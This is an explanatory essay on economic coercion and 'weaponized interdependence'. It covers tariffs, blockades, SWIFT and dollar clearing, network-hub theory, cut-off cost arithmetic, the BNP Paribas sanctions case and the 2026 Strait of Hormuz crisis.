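# Weaponized interdependence and the weakness of norms against economic coercion

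## What economic coercion is

Economic coercion is the threat or imposition of economic loss to make another state, firm or person change its conduct. Governments practise it every year by raising tariffs on a neighbour that refuses a demand, freezing a rival's savings abroad, or refusing to sell a fuel or machine that the other side cannot easily buy elsewhere. Some of this leverage comes from control over the hubs of payment networks, supply chains and technology. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman call using such control to gather information or deny access "weaponized interdependence".

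States regularly use economic pressure, but none has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945. Nine states now possess nuclear weapons, and three of them, the United States, Russia and China, are among the most regular users of economic pressure. One common explanation for the restraint on nuclear weapons is that a taboo developed against using them. A norm is a shared standard of proper conduct that actors expect one another to follow. A taboo is a norm so strong that people hardly consider breaking it, and they react with revulsion as well as disapproval when someone does. There is no such taboo against economic pressure. Part of the reason is surely that losing trade is milder than losing a city, but economic weapons have at times killed people on a very large scale.

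### Coercion, denial, bargaining and force

A coercer wants something from its target. In January 2025 President Trump threatened Colombia with a 25 per cent tariff after the Colombian government turned back two military planes carrying deported migrants. Colombia agreed within hours to accept the flights, and the tariff never took effect. A count of cases that includes only imposed sanctions leaves out threats like this one, which succeeded without being carried out.

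Denial means withholding goods, money or technology to weaken a target, whatever the target then does. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies ran a committee called CoCom, which kept lists of militarily useful goods that members would not sell to the Soviet bloc. Moscow could not obtain the listed machine tools by giving way in a particular dispute, because the lists were meant to weaken the Soviet military. A government under coercion can end the pressure by complying, but one facing denial must do without the goods, smuggle them, or learn to make them itself. In practice, one measure can serve both purposes, and officials do not always make clear which they intend.

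In economic bargaining, each side offers something the other wants. Under a trade agreement that took effect in 2019, the European Union began to phase out tariffs on Japanese cars while Japan lowered tariffs on European cheese. If the talks had failed, the two would have kept trading on the old terms. Other cases are often less clear, because a refusal to trade may or may not be a threat.

Economic pressure works by taxing or withholding an exchange. Armed force, such as the air attacks that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, works by destroying, seizing or physically blocking things.

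Coercion and denial are different purposes, and a state can pursue either through economic pressure, armed force or both. For example, it can send warships to inflict an economic loss in support of a demand.

### The instruments

The usual instruments are these:

- A tariff is a tax on imports. Aimed at one country's goods, it hurts that country's exporters, though importers and shoppers at home usually pay part of the bill.
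- An asset freeze stops an owner from moving or selling property that lies within the freezing state's reach. In 2022 Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves in this way.
- A payment ban forbids banks to handle the target's transactions. A country that cannot pay or receive payment has trouble trading even in goods that nobody has banned.
- An export control is a legal requirement to obtain a government licence before sending listed goods, software or technology to foreign users. The pressure comes from refusing the licence, delaying it or attaching conditions.
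- A boycott is a refusal to buy. Consumers can organise one without any government.
- In a supply cut-off the seller stops delivering something the buyer relies on, as Arab oil producers did to the United States and the Netherlands in October 1973 over their support for Israel.

None of these needs a soldier. A bank that ignores a payment ban faces a fine, a prosecution or the loss of its licence.

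### Blockade and the League's economic weapon

A blockade is a borderline case between economic coercion and force. It causes economic loss by stopping ships from carrying goods to or from the target's ports, but the navy that imposes it must be ready to shoot. On 26 November 2026 the US military fired precision munitions into the stern of the *Pacific Archer*, a Palau-flagged commercial ship that had left the Iranian port of Bandar Abbas and tried to run the American blockade. The crew was unharmed, according to The Straits Times' *US disables ship trying to leave Iran* (2026).

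The historian Nicholas Mulder's book *The Economic Weapon* (2022) traces modern sanctions to the First World War blockade, in which Britain and its allies tried to cut Germany off from finance, raw materials and food. Alexander Watson wrote in the *Literary Review* that about 400,000 civilians had died of starvation and illnesses related to malnutrition by the time the Allies lifted the blockade in July 1919, eight months after the fighting ended. Mulder puts the figure at 300,000 to 400,000, but reviews of his book differ on which population this covers. Tocqueville 21's *Book Forum* (2022) applies it to Germany, while a review on the CIA's website applies it to Germany and Austria-Hungary together. The *World Trade Review*'s review of the book adds another 500,000 deaths in the Ottoman provinces of the Middle East.

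Air raids, by comparison, killed perhaps 2,000 civilians in that war, according to the historian Adam Tooze in *Chartbook 80 The Economic Weapon*. Gas killed very few civilians. In 1919, these numbers would have justified a taboo on blockade more than one on bombers or gas. Yet the Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas in war, while governments made economic isolation an official instrument of peace.

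Mulder explains the choice partly by a belief he considers mistaken. According to Tocqueville 21's summary of his account, officials on both sides came to think that the blockade had won the war. The victors built the blockade into the League of Nations, which they founded in 1919 to prevent another war. Article 16 of the League's Covenant required members to cut all trade and financial relations with any member that went to war in breach of its promises. States could thus use a wartime measure against a country with which they were formally at peace. President Woodrow Wilson recommended it to American audiences as a "peaceful, silent, deadly remedy". Its backers hoped that governments would fear isolation so much that the League would seldom have to impose it.

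That hope resembles later thinking about nuclear deterrence, but the outcome was different. The Toynbee Prize Foundation's *The Rise of Sanctions as a Tool of Modern War* (2023), an interview with Mulder, describes how sanctions evolved from a deterrent into a tool in active use. The League imposed sanctions on Italy in 1935 for invading Ethiopia, but left oil off the list and dropped the sanctions the following year, after Italy had won. Mulder does not conclude that sanctions were powerless. Farrell's review, *The Modern History of Economic Sanctions* (2022), describes the League in Mulder's book as neither ridiculous nor doomed. Mulder's more troubling argument is that Germany and Japan took the threat seriously. They feared another blockade and sought raw materials they could control themselves, by conquest if necessary, so sanctions strengthened the nationalism they were meant to check.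 It is hard to judge how much weight this argument deserves, because both governments had other reasons to expand.

The wartime blockade also served as both denial and coercion. Until the armistice of November 1918, the Allies were mainly weakening an enemy's war economy, which is denial. Afterwards they kept the blockade in place while Germany's new government weighed the peace terms, and it became a means of coercion.

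### The Strait of Hormuz in 2026

The largest recent case also involves both trade and armed force. The Strait of Hormuz, between Iran and the Arabian Peninsula, is the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. About a quarter of the world's seaborne oil trade and a fifth of its liquefied natural gas passed through it in 2025, according to *The Middle East and Global Energy Markets*, a briefing by the International Energy Agency (IEA), which coordinates the emergency oil stocks of its 32 member countries.

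Iran answered the attacks of 28 February by threatening and striking ships in the strait with drones, missiles and small boats. According to Brookings' *From chokepoint to crisis* (2026), a few attacks stopped the traffic largely by making insurance unavailable or ruinously expensive and crews unwilling to sail, so Iran did not need to stop each vessel. Iran kept exporting about 2 million barrels a day of its own crude until 13 April, when the United States began a naval blockade of Iran. Iran also began charging ships for passage. Some reports put the fee at $1 a barrel, or about $2 million for a very large tanker, with preference for ships from friendly states.

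According to the US Energy Information Administration's *Global Energy Security Data* (2026), oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz fell from 21.6 million barrels a day in the last quarter of 2025 to 14.9 million in the first quarter of 2026 and 4.9 million in the second. Shipments of liquefied natural gas fell from 10.5 billion cubic feet a day to 0.8 billion over the same period. The 2026 numbers are estimates that the agency revises often, because ships' tracking signals in the strait have been unreliable since the end of February. The International Energy Agency (IEA) calls this the largest supply disruption in the history of the oil market. In its annual outlook, the IEA calculated that the world had lost 2.8 billion barrels of Gulf oil by November, as Anews reported in *Hormuz supply shock reshaping how countries meet their energy needs* (2026).

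Iran and the United States have both treated access to the sea as something to trade. In April, Iran declared the Strait of Hormuz open to ships that kept to a route under its supervision, but Trump said the American blockade would stay until the two sides had completed a deal (The Maritime Executive, *Iran Announces "Opening" of Strait of Hormuz*, 2026). In June they signed an agreement under which Iran would reopen the strait and Washington would lift its blockade (Gulf News, *Ships surge out of Hormuz as Iran peace deal takes hold*, 2026). The agreement collapsed in July. By 14 August transit was close to a standstill again, and the United States said it could keep up the blockade indefinitely (Saul, Stewart and Ali, *Hormuz traffic slows further after US threatens more economic pressure on Iran*, 2026). Negotiators in New York discussed a phased exchange in September, but neither side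 wanted to give up its leverage first, according to sources close to the talks (MarineLink, *US, Iran Explore Phased Deal to Reopen Hormuz, End Blockade*, 2026). On 1 December Iran's Revolutionary Guards said that three tankers had hit mines on a route the Guards had not authorised. Iran still refused to restore normal shipping unless Washington lifted the blockade and ended the war (The Straits Times, *Iran says three tankers hit naval mines near the Strait of Hormuz*).

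Both governments' purpose in this is coercion, since each has named what the other must do to get relief, but their means is force. Much of the loss from Iran's actions falls on countries that are not party to the war. Importers in Asia bought about 80 per cent of the oil that crossed the strait in 2025, and Iran's leverage over Washington comes partly from its effect on the world oil price.

That leverage may not last. Schuler (2026) reported in *Gulf Oil Exports Recover as Hormuz Shipping Struggles* that Gulf oil exports by all routes had recovered by October to 18.4 million barrels a day, 26 per cent below the pre-war level, although vessel traffic in the strait was still down about 65 per cent in November. Pipelines and transfers between ships account for much of the gap between exports and strait traffic. In the IEA's scenario for a strait that stays dangerous for years, the volume that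 needs to pass through it falls from 20 million barrels a day before the crisis to 8.5 million in 2030 and below 2 million by 2035, according to Anews.

### Older theories of economic power

In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman gave the first systematic account of how trade makes a state powerful. He identified two effects. The "supply effect" is that trade provides goods that strengthen the state, including for war. The "influence effect" is that other countries come to depend on trading with the state, which gives it power over them because it can stop the trade. This power is greater when the partner gains more from the trade and would find it slower and more painful to replace. Hirschman's main case was German trade with south-eastern Europe in the 1930s. By 1938 Germany took more than half of Bulgaria's exports, while Bulgaria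 accounted for less than two per cent of Germany's trade, so a break would have hurt Bulgaria far more than Germany. This gave Germany influence even without threats, because Bulgarian exporters had their own reasons to want good relations.

Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye generalised the point in *Power and Interdependence* (1977). Two countries are interdependent when breaking the relationship would harm both. If it would harm one less, that country has the advantage, and Keohane and Nye called this asymmetric interdependence. They also distinguished sensitivity, which is how much a shock harms a country before it changes its policies, from vulnerability, which is how much the shock still harms it after it has adapted as best it can. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz illustrates the difference. The United States was clearly sensitive even though it is the world's largest oil producer. By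 Brookings' figures, its drivers were paying about $1.50 a gallon more for petrol in mid-May than before the war. Among the Gulf exporters, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates could send crude through pipelines that avoid the strait. Kuwait, Qatar and Bahrain had no such pipelines and were far more vulnerable. Vulnerability matters more to a would-be coercer, because a target that is only sensitive can wait while it adapts.

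David Baldwin's *Economic Statecraft* (1985) examined whether such pressure works. It covered more than coercion, including any attempt by a government to influence others through resources that have a market price, so aid and trade concessions counted along with sanctions. Baldwin argued that compliance by the target was a poor test of sanctions, though many scholars at the time relied on it to conclude that they usually failed. A government may also want to reassure allies, warn other states off, or increase the penalty for defiance, and it can achieve these aims to some degree even if the target does not comply. He also argued for comparing sanctions with the alternatives actually available, taking into account the expense and harm of each. On that basis he reconsidered cases that others had judged failures, including the League of Nations' sanctions against Italy. His argument also helps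 explain why governments use economic pressure so often. A leader who finds a protest too weak and a war too damaging may choose sanctions without much confidence that the target will comply.

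## How control of a network hub becomes leverage

Hirschman's theory, like Keohane and Nye's, deals mostly with pairs of countries and how badly a break would hurt each side. It does less to explain a case like the American sanctions on Iran in 2018, which threatened even foreign firms with no presence in the United States. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, looked for the explanation in the shape of the networks that carry money, data and goods. They argue that firms build hubs for efficiency, that a few states happen to govern the places where the hubs are, and that some of those states have the laws and agencies to exploit the hubs.

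### Why networks grow lopsided

A network consists of nodes, such as banks, and ties between them, such as the channels over which banks send each other payment instructions. In most large networks, a few nodes have far more ties than the others. If every node had about the same number of ties, no single node would matter much to the rest.

Farrell and Newman give several reasons why networks centralise around a few hubs. A newcomer is slightly more likely to connect to a node that already has many ties, so a small early lead can grow into a large one. Some services also become more useful as more people join. A messaging system that reaches 10,000 banks is worth more to a new member than one that reaches fifty. Centralisation also saves money, because connecting 100 members directly to one another takes 4,950 lines, while connecting each of them to a central exchange takes 100. Finally,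 more information reaches well-connected nodes, which gives others another reason to link to them.

Leaving a hub is hard because a bank that moves to a better system gains little unless the banks it deals with move too. A rival system therefore has to attract many banks at once. Keohane and Nye expected other hubs to form and the imbalances to shrink over time. Farrell and Newman think imbalances in the most important networks have grown instead, and that they reinforce themselves at least in the short to medium term.

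The history of SWIFT, the Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication, shows how control of a network hub can become leverage without anyone planning it. In the early 1970s banks sent international payment instructions by public telegram and telex, which were slow and insecure. First National City Bank of New York, later Citibank, developed an electronic system and hoped to sell it to other banks. European banks and the bank's American competitors did not want to depend on a rival, so a group of them founded SWIFT in 1973 as a cooperative to carry payment instructions between banks. The founders put its headquarters near Brussels to stay out of the rivalry between New York and London.

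In 1977 about 500 firms in 22 countries used SWIFT. By 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries and carried over 6.5 billion messages a year. Competition policy led more institutions to rely on it. After SWIFT refused to admit the French post office, the European Commission found in 1997 that it held a monopoly and had to give open access. SWIFT's founders wanted to avoid depending on one American bank, but the American government could use the hub they built.

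### Jurisdiction, institutions and the two effects

The hubs of the world economy lie mostly in rich industrial countries, above all in the United States, whose firms led the most recent round of globalisation. Farrell and Newman argue that a state can turn a hub into power only if it has physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions that let it give orders to the hub's operators. If several states share jurisdiction, they may have to act together.

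A state that meets both conditions can gain two kinds of advantage. The panopticon effect is the power to observe others through the information that passes through a hub. It is named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which one or a few people could watch everyone else. A government that can read the instructions a foreign bank sends through a hub does not need spies in the bank. The chokepoint effect is the power to cut others off from a network by controlling its hub. Losing access harms them because any alternatives are much less efficient.

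Both effects are older than computers. Before the First World War, Britain dominated shipping, insurance, finance and submarine telegraph cables. Its planners could track strategic goods and drew up plans to disrupt an enemy's trade. Germany responded by trying to develop wireless communication that did not depend on British cables.

Observing a network's users and cutting them off require different institutions, and a state may have those for only one. To observe, it may need only the legal power to demand records, or an intelligence agency with access to the cables. To cut someone off, it must be able to forbid private companies to serve them and punish companies that disobey. The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control does this. The European Union had no equivalent when Farrell and Newman wrote, and it could use its power over SWIFT only when its member states agreed unanimously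 on sanctions.

### Two tests: SWIFT and the internet

Farrell and Newman compared SWIFT with the internet. The United States and the EU both had power over SWIFT, so the theory implied that they could use it to observe others and to cut them off, as long as the two agreed. The United States alone had jurisdiction over the internet's main hubs and could compel companies to hand over data, but it had no institutions for making them shut other states out. Farrell and Newman therefore expected it to use the internet to observe other states but not to cut them off.

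In 1992 the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that combats money laundering, asked SWIFT for access to its records. SWIFT refused, arguing that it only carried messages, like a telephone operator. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury concluded that it could enforce subpoenas against SWIFT, and SWIFT gave way. SWIFT could not easily resist because it kept a copy of its records in Virginia. The Treasury used the data, at first secretly, to trace terrorist finance. Some Europeans objected on civil-liberties grounds, but the dominant coalition in EU politics accepted the programme as long as the United States shared the results.

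In 2012, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under an EU regulation that Washington had pressed for. This use of the chokepoint effect fits the theory, because both jurisdictions wanted it. The 2018 case fits less well, because the EU opposed a new disconnection but SWIFT still removed important Iranian institutions under the threat of American sanctions, while publicly citing the stability of the financial system. Farrell and Newman thought the United States might have struggled in 2012 to act against concerted European opposition. It managed to do so six years later, which suggests that shared jurisdiction protects a hub less than their argument implies when one of the states can threaten the hub with its own penalties.

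The internet also came to depend on hubs, although its designers had meant it to have no centre, so that data could find another route if one failed. By Farrell and Newman's account, about 300 undersea cables carried 97 per cent of the traffic between continents, and a handful of American companies dominated search, social media and online commerce. Michael Hayden, a former director of the US National Security Agency, described the American position as "a home game for us". The agency exploited this position on a large scale after 2001. Under its PRISM programme it obtained foreigners' data from technology companies, and it copied traffic in bulk from the equipment of telecommunications firms such as AT&T.

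The US government seldom tried to cut anyone off from the internet. Since the 1990s it had left online business largely to regulate itself, so it had few ways to order technology companies to act against foreign users. It even made exceptions to its sanctions on Iran so that companies could supply communication technology there. During the 2009 protests in Iran, an American official made an unusual request, asking Twitter to postpone a technical shutdown because protesters were using the service. The request was controversial, and the government did not publicly repeat it.

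Successive administrations also believed that an open internet would spread democracy and help American companies, so they may not have wanted a chokepoint even if they could have had one. Farrell and Newman give weight to both this explanation and the lack of suitable institutions. The internet case is therefore good evidence that a state can control hubs without using them to exclude others, but weaker evidence that the lack of institutions prevented it from doing so. Restraint based on policy could end sooner than restraint based on missing institutions, because a new president can change policy faster than Congress can build an agency.

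### How hubs differ from large markets and one-sided trade

Farrell and Newman distinguish hub power from two more familiar kinds of economic power, in which the coercer withholds its own business. One is market power, by which they mean the leverage of a country whose market is so large that others will make concessions to sell there. (Economists more often use the term for a seller's ability to charge more than a competitive price.) Trump's tariff threat against Colombia in 2025 relied on the size of the American market. The other is bilateral dependence, such as Bulgaria's reliance on German trade in the 1930s.

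A state that controls a hub can also interrupt business between third parties. If a bank in one country pays a bank in another through SWIFT, a government with power over SWIFT can see or stop the payment even if none of its citizens is part of the transaction. A country that loses a trading partner can look for a new one, but it may need the same hub to pay the new partner. Farrell and Newman argue that if the United States and the EU could have closed only their own markets, their targets could readily have turned to other financial partners.

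"Weaponized Interdependence" used oil as an example of a market with enough buyers and sellers to have no single point of control. The 2026 closure of the Strait of Hormuz qualifies this, because importers could choose among many producers, but much of the oil still had to leave by one route. However, Iran held the strait by force rather than through a regulator's authority over the companies using it.

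### Criticisms of the idea

In *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, a 2021 volume he edited with Farrell and Newman, the political scientist Daniel Drezner accepted that the phenomenon was real but doubted that it was as common as people claimed. He complained that commentators had begun to describe almost anything as weaponized, partly to attract attention and inflate threats. American officials worried that Russia would exploit its gas pipelines, but Drezner judged its record of extracting concessions uneven at best, and Mikhail Krutikhin's chapter deals with Russia's ineffective use of the gas company Gazprom in Europe. Officials also worried that China would trap foreign borrowers with infrastructure loans, but scholars still disputed whether, and how far, it had done so. Fears that China would exploit its position in medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic had proved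 exaggerated.

Drezner attributes the unevenness to countries' wariness of joining a network that a rival government has visibly built. Networks built by private firms and non-profit bodies arouse less suspicion. Countries also join more readily when the state at the centre does not yet understand its leverage, because its inaction reassures them. The United States was central to world finance long before it made much use of financial sanctions, and Treasury officials at first resisted using them. His account implies that a hub is most dangerous before anyone has thought of using it for coercion, and that each such use makes the next network harder to build.

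Farrell and Newman, who refine their argument in the volume's last chapter, had already granted part of this in 2019. They wrote that many markets do not rest on lopsided networks, and that states under threat would try to isolate themselves, build alternatives or turn the network against its owner. They thought the greatest danger to American power was the possible defection of allies, who control important nodes or could plausibly set up their own. These concessions answer the charge that they claimed too much for the idea, but Drezner also questions whether the power achieves anything, which the concessions do not address.

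Drezner argues that controlling a hub makes coercion easier to attempt but not much more likely to succeed. A state at the centre of a network needs less help from allies and sacrifices less with each attempt, so it can use pressure against more targets, including its friends. When he wrote, the Trump administration's financial sanctions had not won concessions from Iran or Venezuela, although the threat of penalties had worked against American allies in Europe. US measures also threatened to bankrupt the Russian aluminium company Rusal and the Chinese telecommunications firm ZTE, an outcome the administration had neither expected nor intended.

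### How much a target will concede

In *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2025) restate the argument in a form that helps explain how a powerful threat can fail. The target can comply, which harms its interests, or refuse and suffer the punishment. It will comply only if that leaves it no worse off than refusing would. The coercer can therefore obtain no more than the loss that the target avoids by complying. They call this limit the participation constraint.

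Whether a threat to cut off a country succeeds depends on what is demanded. If a cut-off would reduce the country's consumption by 5 per cent, its government might change a vote at the United Nations to avoid that, but it would refuse to give up a weapons programme that it valued more highly. A European bank with a large American business and a small Iranian one would readily give up the Iranian business to keep the American one, which is consistent with the pattern Drezner observed.

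If both sides knew all this exactly and believed each other, the coercer would ask for slightly less than the target stood to lose, and nobody would carry out a threat. In practice, governments cut countries off, sometimes because one side has misjudged the other and sometimes because they want to deny the target access rather than coerce it. The target may also doubt the threat, because a cut-off hurts the coercer's own exporters. Clayton and colleagues point out that a state dealing with many targets over many years may accept such a loss in one dispute so that other targets believe its threats later.

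A state can increase its leverage by linking its different relationships with a target. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Framework for Geoeconomics*, model a "joint threat", in which a target that breaks its word in one relationship loses several. Consider a poor country that borrows from China. If default would cost it only future loans, it might default, so a lender would offer it little. If default would also cost it Chinese construction services and trade, it can credibly promise to repay a larger loan. China can then ask for political favours in return, up to the value of the whole arrangement. Clayton and colleagues apply the model to the Belt and Road Initiative, the Chinese lending programme at the centre of claims about debt traps. In their model, the threat that enforces the arrangement also benefits the borrower, so the arrangement is partly a bargain.

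A concession may also benefit the coercer more than it hurts the target. The United States pressed European governments and firms to stop using equipment from Huawei, a Chinese telecommunications company. In the model, such equipment is more valuable to each user when others use it too. Each European buyer that complied therefore made Huawei less attractive to countries that Washington could not pressure directly, but the buyer considered only its own loss in deciding.

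### The arithmetic of a cut-off

The size of the avoided loss depends on how much of the supply the coercer controls and how easily the target can use something else. Economists measure ease of switching by the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is 3 and one supplier's price rises by 1 per cent relative to another's, the buyer's purchases from the first supplier fall by about 3 per cent relative to its purchases from the second. For simplicity, economists usually assume that σ stays constant however much the buyer has already switched.

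Let s be the share of the target's spending on an input that goes to suppliers under the coercer's control. In the constant-elasticity model each supplier contributes to a sum, in proportion to its share of the buyer's spending, and the cost of the input is that sum raised to the power −1/(σ − 1). Removing suppliers with a combined share s leaves a fraction 1 − s of the sum. If the other suppliers keep their prices unchanged, the cut-off therefore multiplies the cost of the input by

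(1 − s)^(−1/(σ − 1)).

With σ = 3, the exponent is −1/2, so a coercer with half the supply raises the cost by a factor of 1/√0.5 ≈ 1.41. The table gives the factor for other cases.

| Elasticity σ | 50% of supply cut off | 80% cut off | 95% cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4.00 | 25.0 | 400 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 5.00 | 20.0 |
| 3 | 1.41 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 5 | 1.19 | 1.50 | 2.11 |

Clayton and colleagues use the same expression for a whole economy, with s as the share of national spending on everything the coercer can withhold. In logarithms, the country's loss is β × 1/(σ − 1) × log(1/(1 − s)), where β is below 1 and measures how strongly output responds to inputs. If such goods make up a tenth of national spending and σ = 3, the loss is at most about 5 per cent of consumption. Large economies are generally safer, because they buy more of what they need at home.

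The last few percentage points of control matter most because the target has to rely on the supply the coercer doesn't control. With σ = 3, increasing the coercer's share from 50 to 55 per cent raises the cost factor only from 1.41 to 1.49. Increasing it from 90 to 95 per cent halves the remaining supply and raises the factor from 3.16 to 4.47, and at 99 per cent the factor reaches 10. A small ally's decision to join or stay out can therefore make a large difference. If a state with 80 per cent of the supply persuades another with 15 per cent to join it, the cost to the target doubles from 2.24 to 4.47 times the original.

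The same curve means that a target gains a lot from a little diversification. Doubling the supply outside the coercer's reach from 5 to 10 per cent cuts the cost factor by almost a third. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger) estimates that American power relies on financial services and Chinese power on manufacturing. It concludes that countries could gain much security by diversifying a few key inputs, without breaking up world trade.

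The formula also partly explains why joint threats are powerful. Suppose a coercer controls two inputs that can partly replace each other, and the target spends 40 per cent of its budget on each. With σ = 3, losing one input multiplies the target's costs by 1.29. Two increases of that size would compound to a factor of 1.67, but losing both inputs together multiplies costs by 2.24, because the target can no longer use one in place of the other.

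The formula assumes that other suppliers keep their prices unchanged, which is reasonable for a small target. If the coercer cuts off a large buyer, the remaining suppliers may have no spare capacity and charge more, making the true cost higher than the formula gives. Smuggling makes it lower. The formula also fails when σ is 1 or less, because the inputs then complement each other, like engines and wheels, and production stops if any of them is missing.

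If an essential input makes up 1 per cent of a product's cost, even a 4.47-fold increase in its price adds only about 3.5 per cent to the total. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of the materials and machines behind advanced computing, argues that the danger with such inputs is losing them altogether. One company makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and one country produces almost all the world's gallium, a metal used in electronics. A chipmaker could afford to pay more for either, but that would not help if nobody else could supply it.

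The elasticity rises with time. In the first weeks of a cut-off, a factory is limited to its existing machines, designs and contracts. Over several years, its engineers can redesign the product, test other materials and train new suppliers. If a coercer controls 95 per cent of the supply and σ rises from 1.5 to 3, the cost factor falls from 400 to 4.47. If new producers also reduce the coercer's share to 80 per cent, the factor falls to 2.24. This decline illustrates Keohane and Nye's distinction between sensitivity and vulnerability. It also gives the coercer a reason to demand a quick answer. In the model, firms that expect a cut-off move production home before any threat is made, at some loss of efficiency.

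How fast this happens in practice depends on whether anyone pays for the alternatives. China withheld rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics, from Japan during a dispute in 2010, and Drezner wrote a decade later that this had weakened China's ability to coerce in the long term. But sixteen years after the dispute, Akimitsu's 2026 figures still put concentration in rare-earth processing at 8,100 on a scale where 10,000 means a single supplier. That is about what a 90 per cent share for one country would produce, and the formula then gives a cost factor of 3.16 even with σ at 3.

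## How financial sanctions and export controls work

A government that wants to cut someone off from money or technology usually has to act through private companies, because banks hold the accounts and manufacturers own the goods. Financial sanctions (asset freezes and payment bans) and export controls can both produce the chokepoint effect, but financial sanctions are easier to enforce because nearly every international payment in dollars passes through an American bank, which can stop it. With export controls, the authorities may not know where a machine is once it has left its maker.

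### A dollar payment, step by step

Suppose a Turkish food company owes a Malaysian palm-oil producer $2 million. Neither company's bank has an account at the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, so each keeps its dollars at a commercial bank in New York, known as its correspondent. The payment then goes like this:

1. The Turkish bank takes the money from its customer's account and sends its correspondent an instruction through SWIFT. The message names the payer, the payee, their banks and the amount.
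2. The correspondent deducts $2 million from the Turkish bank's New York account. If the Malaysian bank uses the same correspondent, the money simply moves to its account there. Otherwise the Turkish bank's correspondent pays the Malaysian bank's correspondent through Fedwire, which the Federal Reserve runs, or CHIPS, a private system.
3. The Malaysian bank learns from another message that its New York balance has risen, and it pays the producer.

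SWIFT carries payment messages between banks but does not move money. When a Turkish company buys palm oil from Malaysia in dollars, the dollars stay in the United States, and a balance in New York passes from one foreign bank to another. Bankers call this dollar clearing, and it gives the US government power over the sale.

Governments can observe an international payment at SWIFT in Belgium or at the correspondent banks in New York. Since 2010, an agreement with the EU has let the US Treasury request SWIFT data for terrorism investigations. American authorities can also demand the correspondent banks' records.

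Sanctions can stop a dollar payment at SWIFT, which carries the payment instructions, or at a correspondent bank, which moves the money. If SWIFT disconnects a bank, the bank still owns its dollars but has trouble using them. It could send instructions by telex or email, but few other banks would accept the delay and the risk of fraud. A correspondent bank's software compares the names in each message with the lists that the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) publishes. Depending on the type of sanction, the correspondent must either send a forbidden payment back or block it, which means holding the money in an account that nobody can use without OFAC's permission. It must report either action within ten business days.

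A correspondent bank can check only the names it receives. For years, two foreign banks could send their customers' details directly to each other and pass a bank-to-bank transfer through New York that didn't name the customers. SWIFT made this harder in November 2009 by introducing a message format for such transfers that includes the customers' names. Some banks also deleted names from their messages.

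### BNP Paribas and the fear of penalties

The largest penalty for such evasion fell on BNP Paribas, a French bank, which agreed in June 2014 to plead guilty to conspiring to violate American sanctions. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *BNP Paribas Agrees to Plead Guilty and to Pay $8.9 Billion*, the bank moved more than $8.8 billion through the United States for Sudanese, Iranian and Cuban clients between 2004 and 2012. It hid the Sudanese business by using "satellite banks". A compliance officer had found that nine Arab banks used their accounts at BNP only to clear dollars for banks in Sudan. When some Cuban payments were blocked in the United States in 2006, BNP removed the Cuban names from the payment messages and resent the money as a lump sum. The bank continued after its own lawyers told it the conduct was illegal.

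The plea agreement set the penalties at $8.97 billion, nearly all of it forfeiture. New York State's financial regulator also required the bank to part with 13 employees, including the group's chief operating officer. It barred the business lines most involved from clearing dollars through the New York branch for one year.

American law could reach BNP because the payments passed through New York, but it would not ordinarily have covered a payment in euros from Paris to Khartoum. Secondary sanctions fill this gap by penalizing third parties in other countries for dealing with a sanctioned target. They can apply even when no American person, bank or dollar is involved. Under a 2010 law, for example, a foreign bank that knowingly handled significant transactions for certain Iranian banks could lose its correspondent accounts in the United States. Washington thus uses its control over access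 to American banks to influence transactions it does not otherwise control.

The strength of the threat depends on how much the bank needs dollars. In July 2012 the Treasury imposed this penalty on the Bank of Kunlun, a small Chinese bank controlled by a state oil company. Kunlun had little American business to lose, and it kept handling much of China's trade with Iran.

Large banks often go further than the law requires and refuse lawful business with a sanctioned country, which compliance specialists call over-compliance. The BNP case helps explain why, since the bank forfeited about as much as it had moved, many times any plausible profit. Suppose a bank earns 0.2 per cent of a payment's value and would lose the full value if the payment turned out to be illegal. It should then refuse any payment that it thinks has more than a 1 in 500 chance of bringing such a penalty, even before considering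 the possible loss of dollar clearing. Checking who owns a small trading firm in Dubai may also cost more than the fee.

The prosecutors wanted banks to be cautious. Attorney General Eric Holder warned that banks thinking of violating American sanctions "should think twice". Cyrus Vance, the Manhattan district attorney, said that his office's seven large sanctions cases since 2009 had changed how all banks did business. But frightened banks also turn away trade that governments have exempted from sanctions, such as food and medicine.

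Over-compliance also makes sanctions hard to lift. After the nuclear agreement with Iran took effect in January 2016, most large European banks stayed away from the country. The American secretary of state, John Kerry, met European bankers that May to reassure them that they could do legitimate business there. Stuart Levey, who had run the Treasury's sanctions policy and was by then HSBC's chief legal officer, replied in the *Wall Street Journal* that his bank had no intention of doing so. This undermines economic coercion, because a target has little reason to comply if the coercer cannot deliver the relief it promises.

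### Iran, 2012 and 2018

On 15 March 2012, SWIFT announced that it would disconnect Iranian banks from its network (Swift, 2012). The measure covered about 30 banks, according to DW's *SWIFT cuts off Iranian banks* (2012). SWIFT's chief executive, Lazaro Campos, called it "an extraordinary and unprecedented step".

Iran exported about 2.5 million barrels of crude oil a day in 2011 and a little over 1 million in 2013. The disconnection accounts for only part of this drop. The EU, which had been buying about a fifth of Iran's oil exports, banned imports from July 2012 and stopped European companies from insuring Iranian oil shipped elsewhere. The United States threatened foreign banks that paid Iran's central bank for oil, but exempted those in countries that kept reducing their purchases. From February 2013 it also required the remaining buyers to hold Iran's oil revenue in their own countries,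 where Iran could spend it mainly on local goods.

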